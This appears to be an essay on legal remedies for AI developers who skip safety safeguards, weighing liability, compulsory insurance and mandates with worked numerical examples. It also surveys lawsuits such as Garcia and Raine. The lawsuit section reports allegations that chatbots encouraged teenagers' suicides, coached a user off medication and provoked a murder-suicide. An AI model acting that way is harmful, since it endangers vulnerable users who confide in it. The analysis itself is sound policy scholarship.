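# Liability Rules and Safety Mandates as Remedies for Free-Riding on AI Safety

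## Safety free-riding and the two kinds of legal remedy

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. Making such a model safe enough to release takes money and time. Developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as writing software that breaks into other computers. They also train it to refuse harmful requests, add filters for requests that get through, and guard the finished model against theft. A company that does less of this work saves money and reaches the market sooner, but if something goes wrong, much of the loss may fall on people who never bought its product. Economists call such a cost an externality. A firm *internalizes* the cost when it has to bear it and so takes it into account.

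A developer free-rides on safety when it benefits from other developers' safety research, and from the reputation that careful firms have earned for the industry, without paying for its own safeguards. The most obvious candidate is a *follower*, a developer that reaches similar capability some months after the leaders, usually with less money and a smaller safety staff.

Governments have two broad kinds of legal remedy. Liability makes a firm pay after it has caused harm. An *ex ante mandate* is a legal duty, such as testing or an outside audit, that applies before any harm occurs and even if none ever does. Both remedies address skipped safeguards, but neither pays the leader for its research. A court awards damages to the people the follower injured, not to the laboratory whose paper the follower read. A follower that passes a compulsory test with borrowed methods owes no fee to their inventor.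 At most, the two remedies give every developer a stronger reason to want good safety methods. Grants, prizes or tax credits are more promising remedies for a shortage of safety research.

### Borrowed research and skipped safeguards

Suppose a leading laboratory spends two years on a filter that recognizes requests for help with biological weapons, then publishes the method. A follower copies it in a few weeks. The leader's filter works as well as before and the follower's model is safer, so the public gains. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) calls such tools *non-rival*, because one firm's use leaves just as much for the next, and *non-excludable*, because other firms can easily copy or reverse-engineer them after release.

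The problem starts earlier, when a firm decides whether to do the research at all. A firm that pays the whole cost of a tool but captures only part of the benefit will tend to build fewer tools than the public would want. Economists call the benefit that goes to others a spillover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, names spillovers and large upfront costs as reasons why the frontier AI industry supplies too little safety research. (Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a stake in AI insurance, the remedy he favors.) Friedman claims only that firms "plausibly" have too little incentive to invest, and he does not measure how much research goes undone. But Trout also points out that one serious accident would damage the reputation of every developer, much as the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A leader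 that considers this risk has some reason to give its filter away.

The follower might instead read the paper and leave the filter out, because it slows every answer, needs staff to maintain and sometimes blocks harmless questions from paying biologists. The follower then answers faster, saves money and keeps customers, while the public bears the added risk. Competition can spread this kind of free-riding. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn of contagion, in which one company's carelessness weakens its rivals' incentives to be careful.

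Friedman describes the same pressure as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the firms might prefer to slow down together, but each would fall behind if it slowed down alone. His example, from 2025, is Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI. Musk said that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he feared where they might lead, but had concluded that the technology would arrive with or without him and was now going "pedal to the metal". Musk was frank about his motive, but he identified no safeguard that xAI left out, so his statement is weak evidence that anyone acted on that motive in a particular release.

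The law should discourage followers from leaving out the filter, but not from using published safety methods for free. If they had to pay for those methods, some would go without them, and the public would be less safe in the short run.

### One release, five legal rules

van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months a criminal uses the model to build a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, and the worm causes millions of dollars of property damage. The criminal could not have done it without the model, or with a properly safeguarded one. Let the company be a follower, and let one of the victims be a business whose computers the worm has ruined.

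**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It is the default in US tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. Negligence law requires no permission or inspection before the release, though the prospect of a lawsuit may make the follower more careful. After the worm, the business must prove that the follower omitted precautions a reasonable developer would have taken, and that the omission led to the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a departure from the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. The leaders' published research can therefore count against the follower. Once a filter is public and other developers commonly use it, a firm that left it out has a harder time defending the omission as reasonable.

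The follower can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the criminal's act, and courts differ on how readily they accept that defense. Negligence liability may also discourage a firm from investigating its model too closely, because records of a known danger help the plaintiff.

**Strict liability** makes a firm liable for harm it causes, even if it took reasonable care. The business would have to show that the model caused its loss, but the follower would have to pay even if it had copied every known filter. American courts apply one form of this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. However, they are slow to add new activities, and they typically decline to apply the rule to a dangerous object after it has left its maker's control. A released model may well fall outside the rule unless a legislature acts.

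Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the standard comparison between negligence and strict liability. If injurers can pay in full, victims always sue and courts know the right level of care, both rules lead injurers to take the right precautions. They differ over how much of the risky activity people undertake. Under negligence, a careful driver will drive too much because he doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. By analogy, a developer that meets the negligence standard can ignore the remaining danger when it decides how many models to release and how widely. Under strict liability, it would have to consider that danger when deciding whether to release a model at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues object that developers do not collect all the benefits of AI either, so a rule that makes them liable for every harm could stop releases that do more good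 than damage.

Under either rule a court may sometimes add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond compensation, to punish or deter especially reckless conduct.

**Product liability** is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. The business would argue that a model without safeguards was defective, which shifts attention from the follower's conduct to the model it sold. van der Merwe and colleagues describe a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state, so the common label "strict" is misleading. When they wrote, it was uncertain whether software counts as a product, and plaintiffs are now pressing that question in lawsuits against AI developers.

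**Compulsory insurance** is a legal requirement to hold a stated amount of liability cover in order to operate. The follower would have to find a willing insurer before the release and pay premiums whether or not a worm ever appeared. If a worm did harm the business, the insurer would compensate it up to the policy limit, but only if the follower was liable. Compulsory insurance therefore needs one of the liability rules alongside it.

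The case for compulsory liability insurance is that some firms are *judgment-proof*, meaning that they cannot pay in full the damages a court could award against them. Such firms have little reason to insure voluntarily. In an example from Shavell's survey, a person with $10,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of liability cover is paying to insure $90,000 of losses that he could never bear himself. Requiring him to buy the policy makes him take that $90,000 into account when deciding how careful to be, provided that the insurer can observe his care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot, insurance creates *moral hazard*, meaning that he has less incentive to take care because someone else pays for the loss. Shavell notes that a ban on liability insurance can then produce more care than a requirement to buy it.

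An **ex ante mandate** would apply to the follower before the criminal misused its model. The follower might have to test the model for hacking ability, publish a safety plan or admit an auditor, and under a licensing system it would need permission to release the model. A regulator could fine it for skipping the test even if nobody misused the model. The mandate alone would not compensate the business whose computers were ruined, but it would help that business in court, because judges often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence. Compliance normally counts in a firm's favor but doesn't settle the case. A legislature can go further and grant a *safe harbor*, which protects firms that meet a stated standard from some liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of this because a protected firm has less reason to do more than the standard requires, and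 knowledge of AI safety is still immature.

### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), a paper on accidents in general, is the usual starting point for choosing between liability and mandates. It identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell's 2005 survey explains how each one works.

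Liability has an advantage over safety mandates when firms understand their risks better than the state does. A regulator has to know which precautions work and what they cost to write a good safety rule. A court applying the negligence rule needs much the same information, though later. Under strict liability, the court needs to establish the harm and who caused it, while the firm works out which precautions are worth taking. AI developers generally have better technical knowledge than the state, which is one reason to prefer liability, especially strict liability.

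But liability is a weaker remedy when a firm can't pay for the damage it causes. A firm with $50 million that could cause $5 billion of damage can lose at most $50 million, so it has less incentive to take care. Friedman doubts that any AI company could cover the worst cases alone. One of his comparisons is Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage.

Liability is also weaker when those who cause harm might not be sued. Victims may not know who hurt them, or even that anyone did. Shavell's example is a carcinogen that people can neither see nor smell. van der Merwe and colleagues give a similar example for AI, in which a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was.

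Finally, liability tends to cost less to run, because courts and lawyers start work only after an accident. Shavell (2012) developed the point in a simplified model. A regulator checks firms whether or not they have done harm, while a court examines only those that have, so it can examine them in more detail. The saving is largest where accidents are rare, but it presumably matters less in an industry with only a handful of firms to inspect.

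For frontier AI, two of the considerations favour liability and two favour mandates. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) argued that using both remedies is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view of AI, but would choose regulation if they could have only one. These arguments are theoretical, and they don't establish which combination would change a follower's behaviour in particular.

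### Four tests for a remedy

The first test is *internalization by followers*, meaning whether a firm that skips a safeguard bears the risk of skipping it. It combines Shavell's points about knowledge and escape from suit. A follower internalizes little if victims cannot trace the harm to it, or if the court or regulator cannot tell which safeguard was missing. Liability also works through a firm's expectation of being sued, so a developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless will feel little pressure. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that such firms would be the most eager to release their models.

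The second test, from Shavell's list, is whether a firm can pay damages. A remedy that works on a rich leader may have no effect on a start-up that would go bankrupt after the first large judgment. Larger damages do not help if the firm cannot pay them. A duty that takes effect before release, or a solvent insurer, may help.

*Speed of enforcement* is a further consideration that follows from two of Shavell's four when the technology moves quickly, because knowledge goes out of date and a court or agency short of money and staff acts late. A tort claim can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before they produce a precedent. Regulations can also fall out of date. Friedman gives the example of an audit rule for models above a fixed size, which misses dangerous models once developers learn to build them smaller. Speed also matters after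 a *near miss*, an event with limited actual harm that reveals a risk of far greater harm. Ordinary damages cover only the small loss, so they may have little effect on the firm, whereas a regulator with the right powers could order changes at once.

The last test, *exposure to capture*, also grows out of the question of knowledge. *Regulatory capture* occurs when rules or their enforcement are shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. An agency that depends on developers to explain their own technology is easy to capture. Leaders might weaken a testing rule, or make it so expensive that only they can comply, which would burden followers without necessarily making their models safer. Courts across many states are harder to influence than one agency, and van der Merwe and colleagues count this in favor of tort law. But they add that industries have long lobbied legislatures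 to limit lawsuits, and that many of the leading researchers who might testify about reasonable care have close professional and social ties to the companies on trial.

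## A worked example with one leader and one follower

Suppose two developers, a leader and a follower, are about to release equally capable models. All figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Without a certain safeguard, each model has a 2% chance of causing $20bn of harm to outsiders. The safeguard costs $150m and cuts that chance to 0.5%. The leader has $200bn in assets and the follower has $2bn.

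Expected harm is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. For each model, it is $400m without the safeguard and $100m with it. The safeguard therefore reduces expected harm by $300m and costs $150m, so both firms ought to buy it.

Whether they do depends on what each firm stands to lose. If the law makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, a firm that cares only about its average costs will choose the level of care that minimizes

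cost of care + probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

In symbols, the firm minimizes C(x) + p(x) · min(H, A), where x is the level of care, C(x) is its cost, p(x) is the chance of an accident, H is the harm and A is the firm's assets. The socially optimal level of care minimizes C(x) + p(x) · H. The two sums differ only when the harm exceeds the assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) worked out the reasoning, and *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) uses the compact form with min(H, A).

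### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, the leader expects to pay $400m in damages without the safeguard and $100m with it. The safeguard costs $150m and saves the leader $300m, so the leader buys it. The follower can lose at most $2bn, so its expected loss is $40m without the safeguard and $10m with it. It will not spend $150m to save $30m. The other $270m of benefit would go to people the follower could not have compensated.

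A negligence rule gives both firms a somewhat stronger incentive. If courts treat the safeguard as reasonable care, a firm that buys it owes nothing even if an accident happens, so it saves its whole expected payment, which is $400m for the leader and $40m for the follower. The follower still skips the safeguard.

The two rules give different results for firms of middling wealth. Under strict liability, a firm needs $10bn in assets before the safeguard pays for itself, because 1.5% of $10bn is $150m. Under negligence, it needs only $7.5bn. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence induces proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does.

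That proof assumes that care takes effort but no money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can induce more care than negligence when care costs money. Victims can't collect money already spent on a safeguard, so the spending is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. In this example, correcting for this lowers the threshold under strict liability only from $10bn to $9.95bn, still well above the threshold under negligence.

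The example also makes the follower look more careless than it would be, because it offers only one expensive safeguard. Under strict liability, the follower would buy a $10m filter that cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, because its expected liability would fall by $20m. In Shavell's model, where firms can choose any level of care, the very poorest take none and the rest take more as their assets grow. A follower under strict liability will therefore tend to adopt cheap precautions and skip expensive ones.

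### Insurance priced on the safeguard

Compulsory insurance puts more than the follower's own $2bn at stake. Suppose strict liability still applies, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out and can check whether the follower has the safeguard. Each $1bn of cover then costs $20m without the safeguard and $5m with it. With $8bn of cover, the safeguard lowers premiums by $120m and the expected loss of the follower's own assets by $30m. The total saving of $150m equals the cost of the safeguard, so the follower breaks even at $8bn of cover and buys the safeguard if it must hold more.

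Under negligence, $5.5bn of cover would be enough to break even. A follower with the safeguard would owe nothing after an accident, so its premium would fall to zero.

The follower would not choose to buy such a policy, because the policy and the safeguard together would raise its expected costs from $40m to $200m. Shavell shows that a firm would voluntarily insure against harm larger than its assets only if it dislikes risk and has substantial assets to protect.

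### Why a fine can be much smaller than the harm

An ex ante mandate penalizes the omission itself. With strict liability in the background, the follower already saves $30m by buying the safeguard, so the mandate needs an expected penalty above the remaining $120m. If inspectors catch half of the firms that skip the safeguard, the fine has to exceed $240m. (The exact figure is about $245m, because a firm that has paid a fine has less left to lose in a later lawsuit.)

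A $240m fine is little more than 1% of the $20bn harm, and the follower can pay it. Strict liability alone would have the same effect only if a court could collect $10bn. This is because a firm that skips the safeguard pays the fine half the time, but skipping it raises the chance of paying damages by only 1.5 percentage points. Damages must therefore be very large to change a firm's decision, and a poor firm cannot pay them.

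*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives a smaller example. An act has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and brings the person who commits it a benefit of 50. A penalty that applies only after harm will deter him if he has assets of at least 500, while a penalty that is certain to follow the act itself will deter him if he has just 50.

The $240m figure assumes that the regulator knows what the safeguard costs. A regulator that knows the risk but not the cost could set the expected penalty at $270m, the part of the benefit that the follower ignores. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would be $540m. The follower would then buy the safeguard at any price below $300m and skip it above that, which is also the best outcome for society.

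### The decision to release the model

A firm also has to decide whether to release its model. Even with the safeguard, a release costs society $250m, which is $150m for the safeguard plus $100m of remaining expected harm. If we assume, generously, that a firm's earnings measure everything the public gains from its model, the firm should release it only if it expects to earn more than $250m before these costs.

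The table compares four regimes. A firm buys the safeguard when doing so saves it more than the $150m price. The follower releases if it would earn more than the amount in the last column.

| Regime | Leader saves by buying | Follower saves by buying | Follower releases if it expects to earn more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $300m | $30m | $40m |
| Negligence | $400m | $40m | $40m |
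| Strict liability and $18bn of compulsory cover, priced on the safeguard | $300m | $300m | $250m |
| Strict liability and a $300m fine, with half of omissions detected | $450m | $180m | $160m |

The fine makes the follower buy the safeguard, but the follower still profits from releasing a model that would earn $200m, even though that model is not worth its risk to society. Shavell identified this weakness of safety regulation in 1986, noting that a firm that complies does not pay for the expected harm that remains. If the follower must insure for the full harm, it pays for that too. In Shavell's illustration, an electric utility that must insure fully will choose a nuclear plant over a coal plant only if the savings in production exceed the extra accident losses.

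A simpler rule would ban firms with less than, say, $10bn in assets from releasing such models. The follower could no longer release a model without the safeguard, but it also could not release one that was worth the risk. Shavell objects to minimum asset rules for this reason. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2m in assets would shut out owners who could easily pay the $100,000. Similarly, the follower could pay the $100m of expected harm that remains after it buys the safeguard, though it could not pay $20bn.

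### How each result can fail

Suppose victims win compensation after only half of the accidents, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to a particular model. Under strict liability, the safeguard now saves the leader $150m, exactly its price, so even the leader would skip it if the success rate fell any further. Under negligence, the safeguard saves the leader $200m, so the leader still buys it. The follower saves $15m under strict liability and $20m under negligence.

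The break-even level of compulsory cover rises from $8bn to $18bn, so the follower would have to insure against the entire harm. The mandate is much less sensitive because most of its deterrent effect comes from the fine, and the necessary fine rises only from $240m to $270m.

Courts could compensate for the missing claims by doubling the damages in successful cases. Schmitz derives the general formula, in which damages equal the harm divided by the chance of a successful suit. An award of $40bn would fully restore the leader's incentive but leave the follower's unchanged, because the follower loses $2bn whether the court awards $20bn or $40bn. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for using "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms. The example supports their criticism, since larger damages can make up for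 defendants who escape but not for those who cannot pay.

**A cap on fines.** If a statute caps the fine at $100m, the mandate fails even when inspectors catch every omission, because a $150m safeguard saves the follower only $130m ($100m in fines and $30m in damages). With a $10m cap and a 50% chance of detection, the expected saving falls to $35m. AI statutes cap their fines, so whether a mandate works depends heavily on the size of the cap.

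A regulator with the power to stop a release would not need a large fine. Shavell suggests that a court order may be the best way to control a firm that could cause great harm and has few assets.

If the insurer cannot observe whether the follower has bought the safeguard, it has to charge the same premium either way, so buying the safeguard brings no discount. With $8bn of cover, the follower still has its own $2bn at risk in a $20bn accident and saves $30m by buying, just as it did without insurance. With a policy that covers all $20bn, it saves nothing by buying, so it would not buy even the $10m filter that it would have bought uninsured.

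Some precautions are easier to check than others. Shavell points out that an insurer may easily verify that a firm has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. An insurer of AI developers would presumably find it easier to confirm that a filter exists than to judge how hard the staff tried to break it.

Full cover in this case no longer makes the follower take more care, but it still compensates victims and discourages releases that are not worth their risk. The insurer expects the follower to skip the safeguard and charges a premium of $400m, so the follower releases its model only if it expects to earn more than that.

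Suppose the regulator mandates the wrong safeguard, a test that also costs $150m but cuts the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.9%. The test prevents $20m of expected harm, so society loses $130m each time a firm runs it. A $300m fine with a 50% chance of detection is still enough to make the follower comply. The leader has to pay for both the test and the safeguard that works.

Under strict liability alone, neither firm would waste money on the test. The leader would still buy the useful safeguard, but the follower would not.

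### When firms cannot predict the court

The negligence figures so far are based on the assumption that everyone knows what a court will count as reasonable care. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, drop that assumption. In their model, a firm chooses its precautions and learns what the court requires only after an accident. Its expected cost is the cost of its precautions plus the expected harm multiplied by the chance that a court will find those precautions inadequate.

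Extra care makes an accident less likely and also makes such a firm less likely to lose in court. In the 1987 working-paper version, Kolstad and colleagues prove that firms take too much care when the legal standard is only slightly uncertain, because a small extra precaution greatly improves their chances in court. When the standard is very uncertain, firms take too little care, because a careless firm may win and a careful one may lose. Their example of a very uncertain standard is the one for genetic engineering, then a new technology with few precedents, and AI developers face similar uncertainty.

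This can lead even the leader to skip the safeguard. Suppose its lawyers see a 40% chance that a court would find its present precautions inadequate, and a 30% chance that a court would still find them inadequate with the safeguard added. The leader's expected damages are then $160m without the safeguard and $30m with it. Adding the safeguard would save the leader $130m, which is less than the safeguard costs.

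Now suppose that a statute requires every developer to run a basic test, which the leader runs already. The lawyers had seen a 20% chance that a court would demand less than the test, and the statute rules that out. If the probabilities of the remaining outcomes rise in proportion, the chance of losing in court rises to 50% without the safeguard and 37.5% with it. Expected damages become $200m and $37.5m, respectively. The safeguard would now save the leader $162.5m in expected damages, so the leader buys it, even though the statute doesn't mention it.

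Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when negligence law also applies, the legal minimum should generally be below the ideal level of care, because firms respond to it by taking somewhat more care than it requires. But if fear of the courts would already lead firms to take too much care, a legal minimum makes them take even more.

The argument does not extend to the follower, because the model leaves out bankruptcy. The follower can save at most $40m by avoiding liability, so no change in its chances in court will persuade it to spend $150m on the safeguard. It needs a mandate to adopt the safeguard, while a small additional incentive may be enough for the leader.

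Schmitz comes closer to this mixed case. He criticizes Kolstad and colleagues because the regulator in their model could simply order the ideal level of care, which leaves liability with no purpose. In his own model, each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator does not and has to set one minimum level of care for everyone. If all firms are equally rich, and courts adjust damages for the suits that fail, combining liability with the minimum is never better than using the better of the two alone. If some firms are rich and others poor, the combination can be better, because the minimum controls the poor firms and liability leads the rich ones to take more care when they could cause more harm.

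The result requires a large enough share of poor firms. It also assumes, as the invented example does, that a firm's wealth is unrelated to the harm it could cause. When it is worth combining liability with a legal minimum, Schmitz finds that the minimum should be lower than it would be without liability, because a high minimum makes rich firms that could do little harm overspend on safety. He also considers a separate rule for each group, with a legal minimum for poor firms and liability alone for rich ones. That would suit the leader and the follower here, but he warns that people might see it as violating equal protection.

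### Customers, competitors and suppliers

The firms in the example ignore their customers and each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where both matter. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before it competes for customers. The agencies bear the cost of accidents through damaged reputations or penalties. The provider bears none of this cost directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

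Tsoy finds that the competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The provider may invest too little, because its training helps every agency but bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit. The agencies do less safety training when the provider does more, although the total does not fall.

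Tsoy's agencies pay for their own accidents, whereas the follower leaves $18bn of a $20bn harm to others, so the finding about competing agencies does not rule out that competition makes developers like the follower careless. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and studies smaller errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and no firm in his model goes bankrupt. Trout similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders, and expects insurers to have less to correct in the first case because the market already punishes the firm. Even for small errors, firms can invest more than would maximize industry profit and still invest too little to protect the public.

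Tsoy also finds that if the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety investment and profits stay the same. The provider raises its fees to cover the damages it now expects to pay, and the agencies pay in fees what they used to pay for accidents. If the law adds new liability, investment may rise or fall. Each accident costs more, which makes prevention more valuable, but the business as a whole earns less and has less to invest. Investment rises if safety training can prevent most of the new costs.

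The result that moving liability changes only the fees holds only if every firm can pay the damages it owes. Suppose the follower had built its product on the leader's model instead of training its own. Moving liability for the $20bn harm to the leader would make the leader responsible for the $18bn that the follower could not pay, as well as the rest. The leader would then have good reason to demand the $150m safeguard before giving the follower access. Tsoy allows for such demands, because a liable provider bargains over the agencies' safety work as well as the fee.

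Shavell pointed out that extending liability to a richer party, such as a parent company or employer, reduces risk to the degree that this party can control the one who causes the harm. A leader that sells access to its model has some control over its customers, but none over a follower that trains its own model or downloads one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

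## Negligence and product suits against AI developers under existing law

Families brought the first major American lawsuits over harm from AI chatbots in 2024 and 2025, relying mainly on negligence and product liability. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was against a start-up, and *Raine v. OpenAI* is against one of the leading developers. Each concerns a teenager's suicide, a harm far smaller in scale than the $20bn accident in the worked example, but a victim of that accident would have to use much the same law.

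### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters generated by a language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to some of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that she accused the company of lacking proper safeguards against such a relationship and of responding inadequately when her son wrote about harming himself. She also sued the company's two founders, whom Google had rehired in 2024 as part of a $2.7bn licensing deal, and Google itself, which could pay a judgment even if the other defendants could not.

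The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Garcia had no legal claim even if everything she alleged was true. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

Lawyers disagree about whether Judge Conway decided in Garcia's suit that a chatbot is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open after her order. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appears to count her as the first judge to extend product liability to AI models. The order gives some support to both readings, because Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing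 age checks, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.

On January 7, 2026, before a jury had decided whether the company had been careless, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The defendants settled four similar cases at the same time. They did not disclose the terms. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* notes that the agreements still had to be finalized and receive court approval.

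Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months later. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, it listed assets and liabilities of $50m to $100m each. It was losing $8m to $9m a month, largely on computing and staff, and hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it in the bankruptcy. In early December it announced two sales for a total of $44.7m in cash, about five months of losses. Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that state attorneys general who opposed the sales had asked for more time before a judge ruled on the deals.

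Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much Google paid or whether Character Technologies still owed the families money. Other private suits remained open, and those plaintiffs now have to compete with the company's other creditors. Operating losses seem to have contributed more than damages to the company's failure, but plaintiffs have difficulty collecting from it either way.

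### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for negligence and strict product liability, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, their product claim is that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denied responsibility and, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of the product.

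In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under a single judge, without deciding who was at fault. Mondaq later reported that the court had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation in *Raine*, and there appear to be no reports of a ruling on those issues since.

Plaintiffs have filed new cases faster than courts have decided them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026.

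### How long the cases took

The table gives the time from each death in brackets.

| | *Garcia* | *Raine* |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Suit filed | October 2024 (8 months) | August 2025 (4 months) |
| First important order | May 2025 (15 months): most claims may proceed | February 2026 (10 months): coordination with other suits |
| Outcome | January 2026 (23 months): settlement | None reported by December 2026 (20 months) |

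This is quick for a tort case but slow compared with how often AI developers replace their models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in *Raine*, from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month as the coordination order, so any judgment will concern a model that ChatGPT no longer offers. A follower could release a model, earn money from it and replace it before a court ruled on the first motion.

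A lawsuit may change a firm's conduct before a court rules, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Character.AI announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, and said in autumn 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It was also under public pressure, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. The first announcement came ten months after Setzer's death, and the second about twenty months after.

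Courts can move much faster when a plaintiff asks them to prevent harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge issued a temporary order the following week. The order covered only one account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

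### What a plaintiff must prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. A plaintiff who fails on any one of them loses.

The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Developers owe a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. The business whose computers the worm ruined could rely on this duty. The duty is much more limited when people suffer only financial loss or emotional distress. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer would probably have no negligence claim against the developer under existing law.

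Duty is also harder to establish when a third party commits the harmful act. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse of their guns, and states may split over AI in the same way. OpenAI is already raising this defense in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

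Proving breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care, generally requires expert witnesses and the developer's internal records. A plaintiff can sometimes point to a safety statute that the developer violated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that plaintiffs made this argument in four of the eight cases described in the motion to coordinate the OpenAI suits.

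Causation requires that the breach caused the harm and that the connection is not too remote. In chatbot cases, the user's own choices, illness or history are competing explanations. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication before she died. The medical examiner found that she died of epilepsy and had little of the drug in her body, but IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that neither finding establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible.

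A single event can also raise several questions of causation. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the two estates sued separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports a federal ruling that let both suits continue. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot's behavior caused the killing was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the suicide.

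These plaintiffs at least have chat logs that record which model the person used and what it wrote. The business ruined by the worm would have no logs and might never learn which model the criminal had used. If it did find out, the follower could still argue that the criminal would have found another poorly guarded model.

The plaintiff must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm, which in a civil case means a chance of more than 50%. The $150m safeguard in the worked example would prevent three accidents in four, so a victim could meet the standard with that figure alone. The $10m filter would prevent only half of the accidents, just short of the standard. If courts had only such statistics as evidence, a follower could leave out the filter and never lose a case over it, even though the filter's benefits to society far exceed its cost.

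**Damage.** The plaintiff must have suffered an actual loss. A near miss may give nobody a claim worth bringing, and harms such as election interference are hard to classify as personal injury or property damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

A plaintiff who relies on product liability must also persuade the court that the AI system is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

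A recent social media case shows why plaintiffs also plead negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed a young user. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to those features. The judge upheld the verdict in June, but Meta expects to overturn it on appeal, based on the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

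### Published safeguards as evidence against followers

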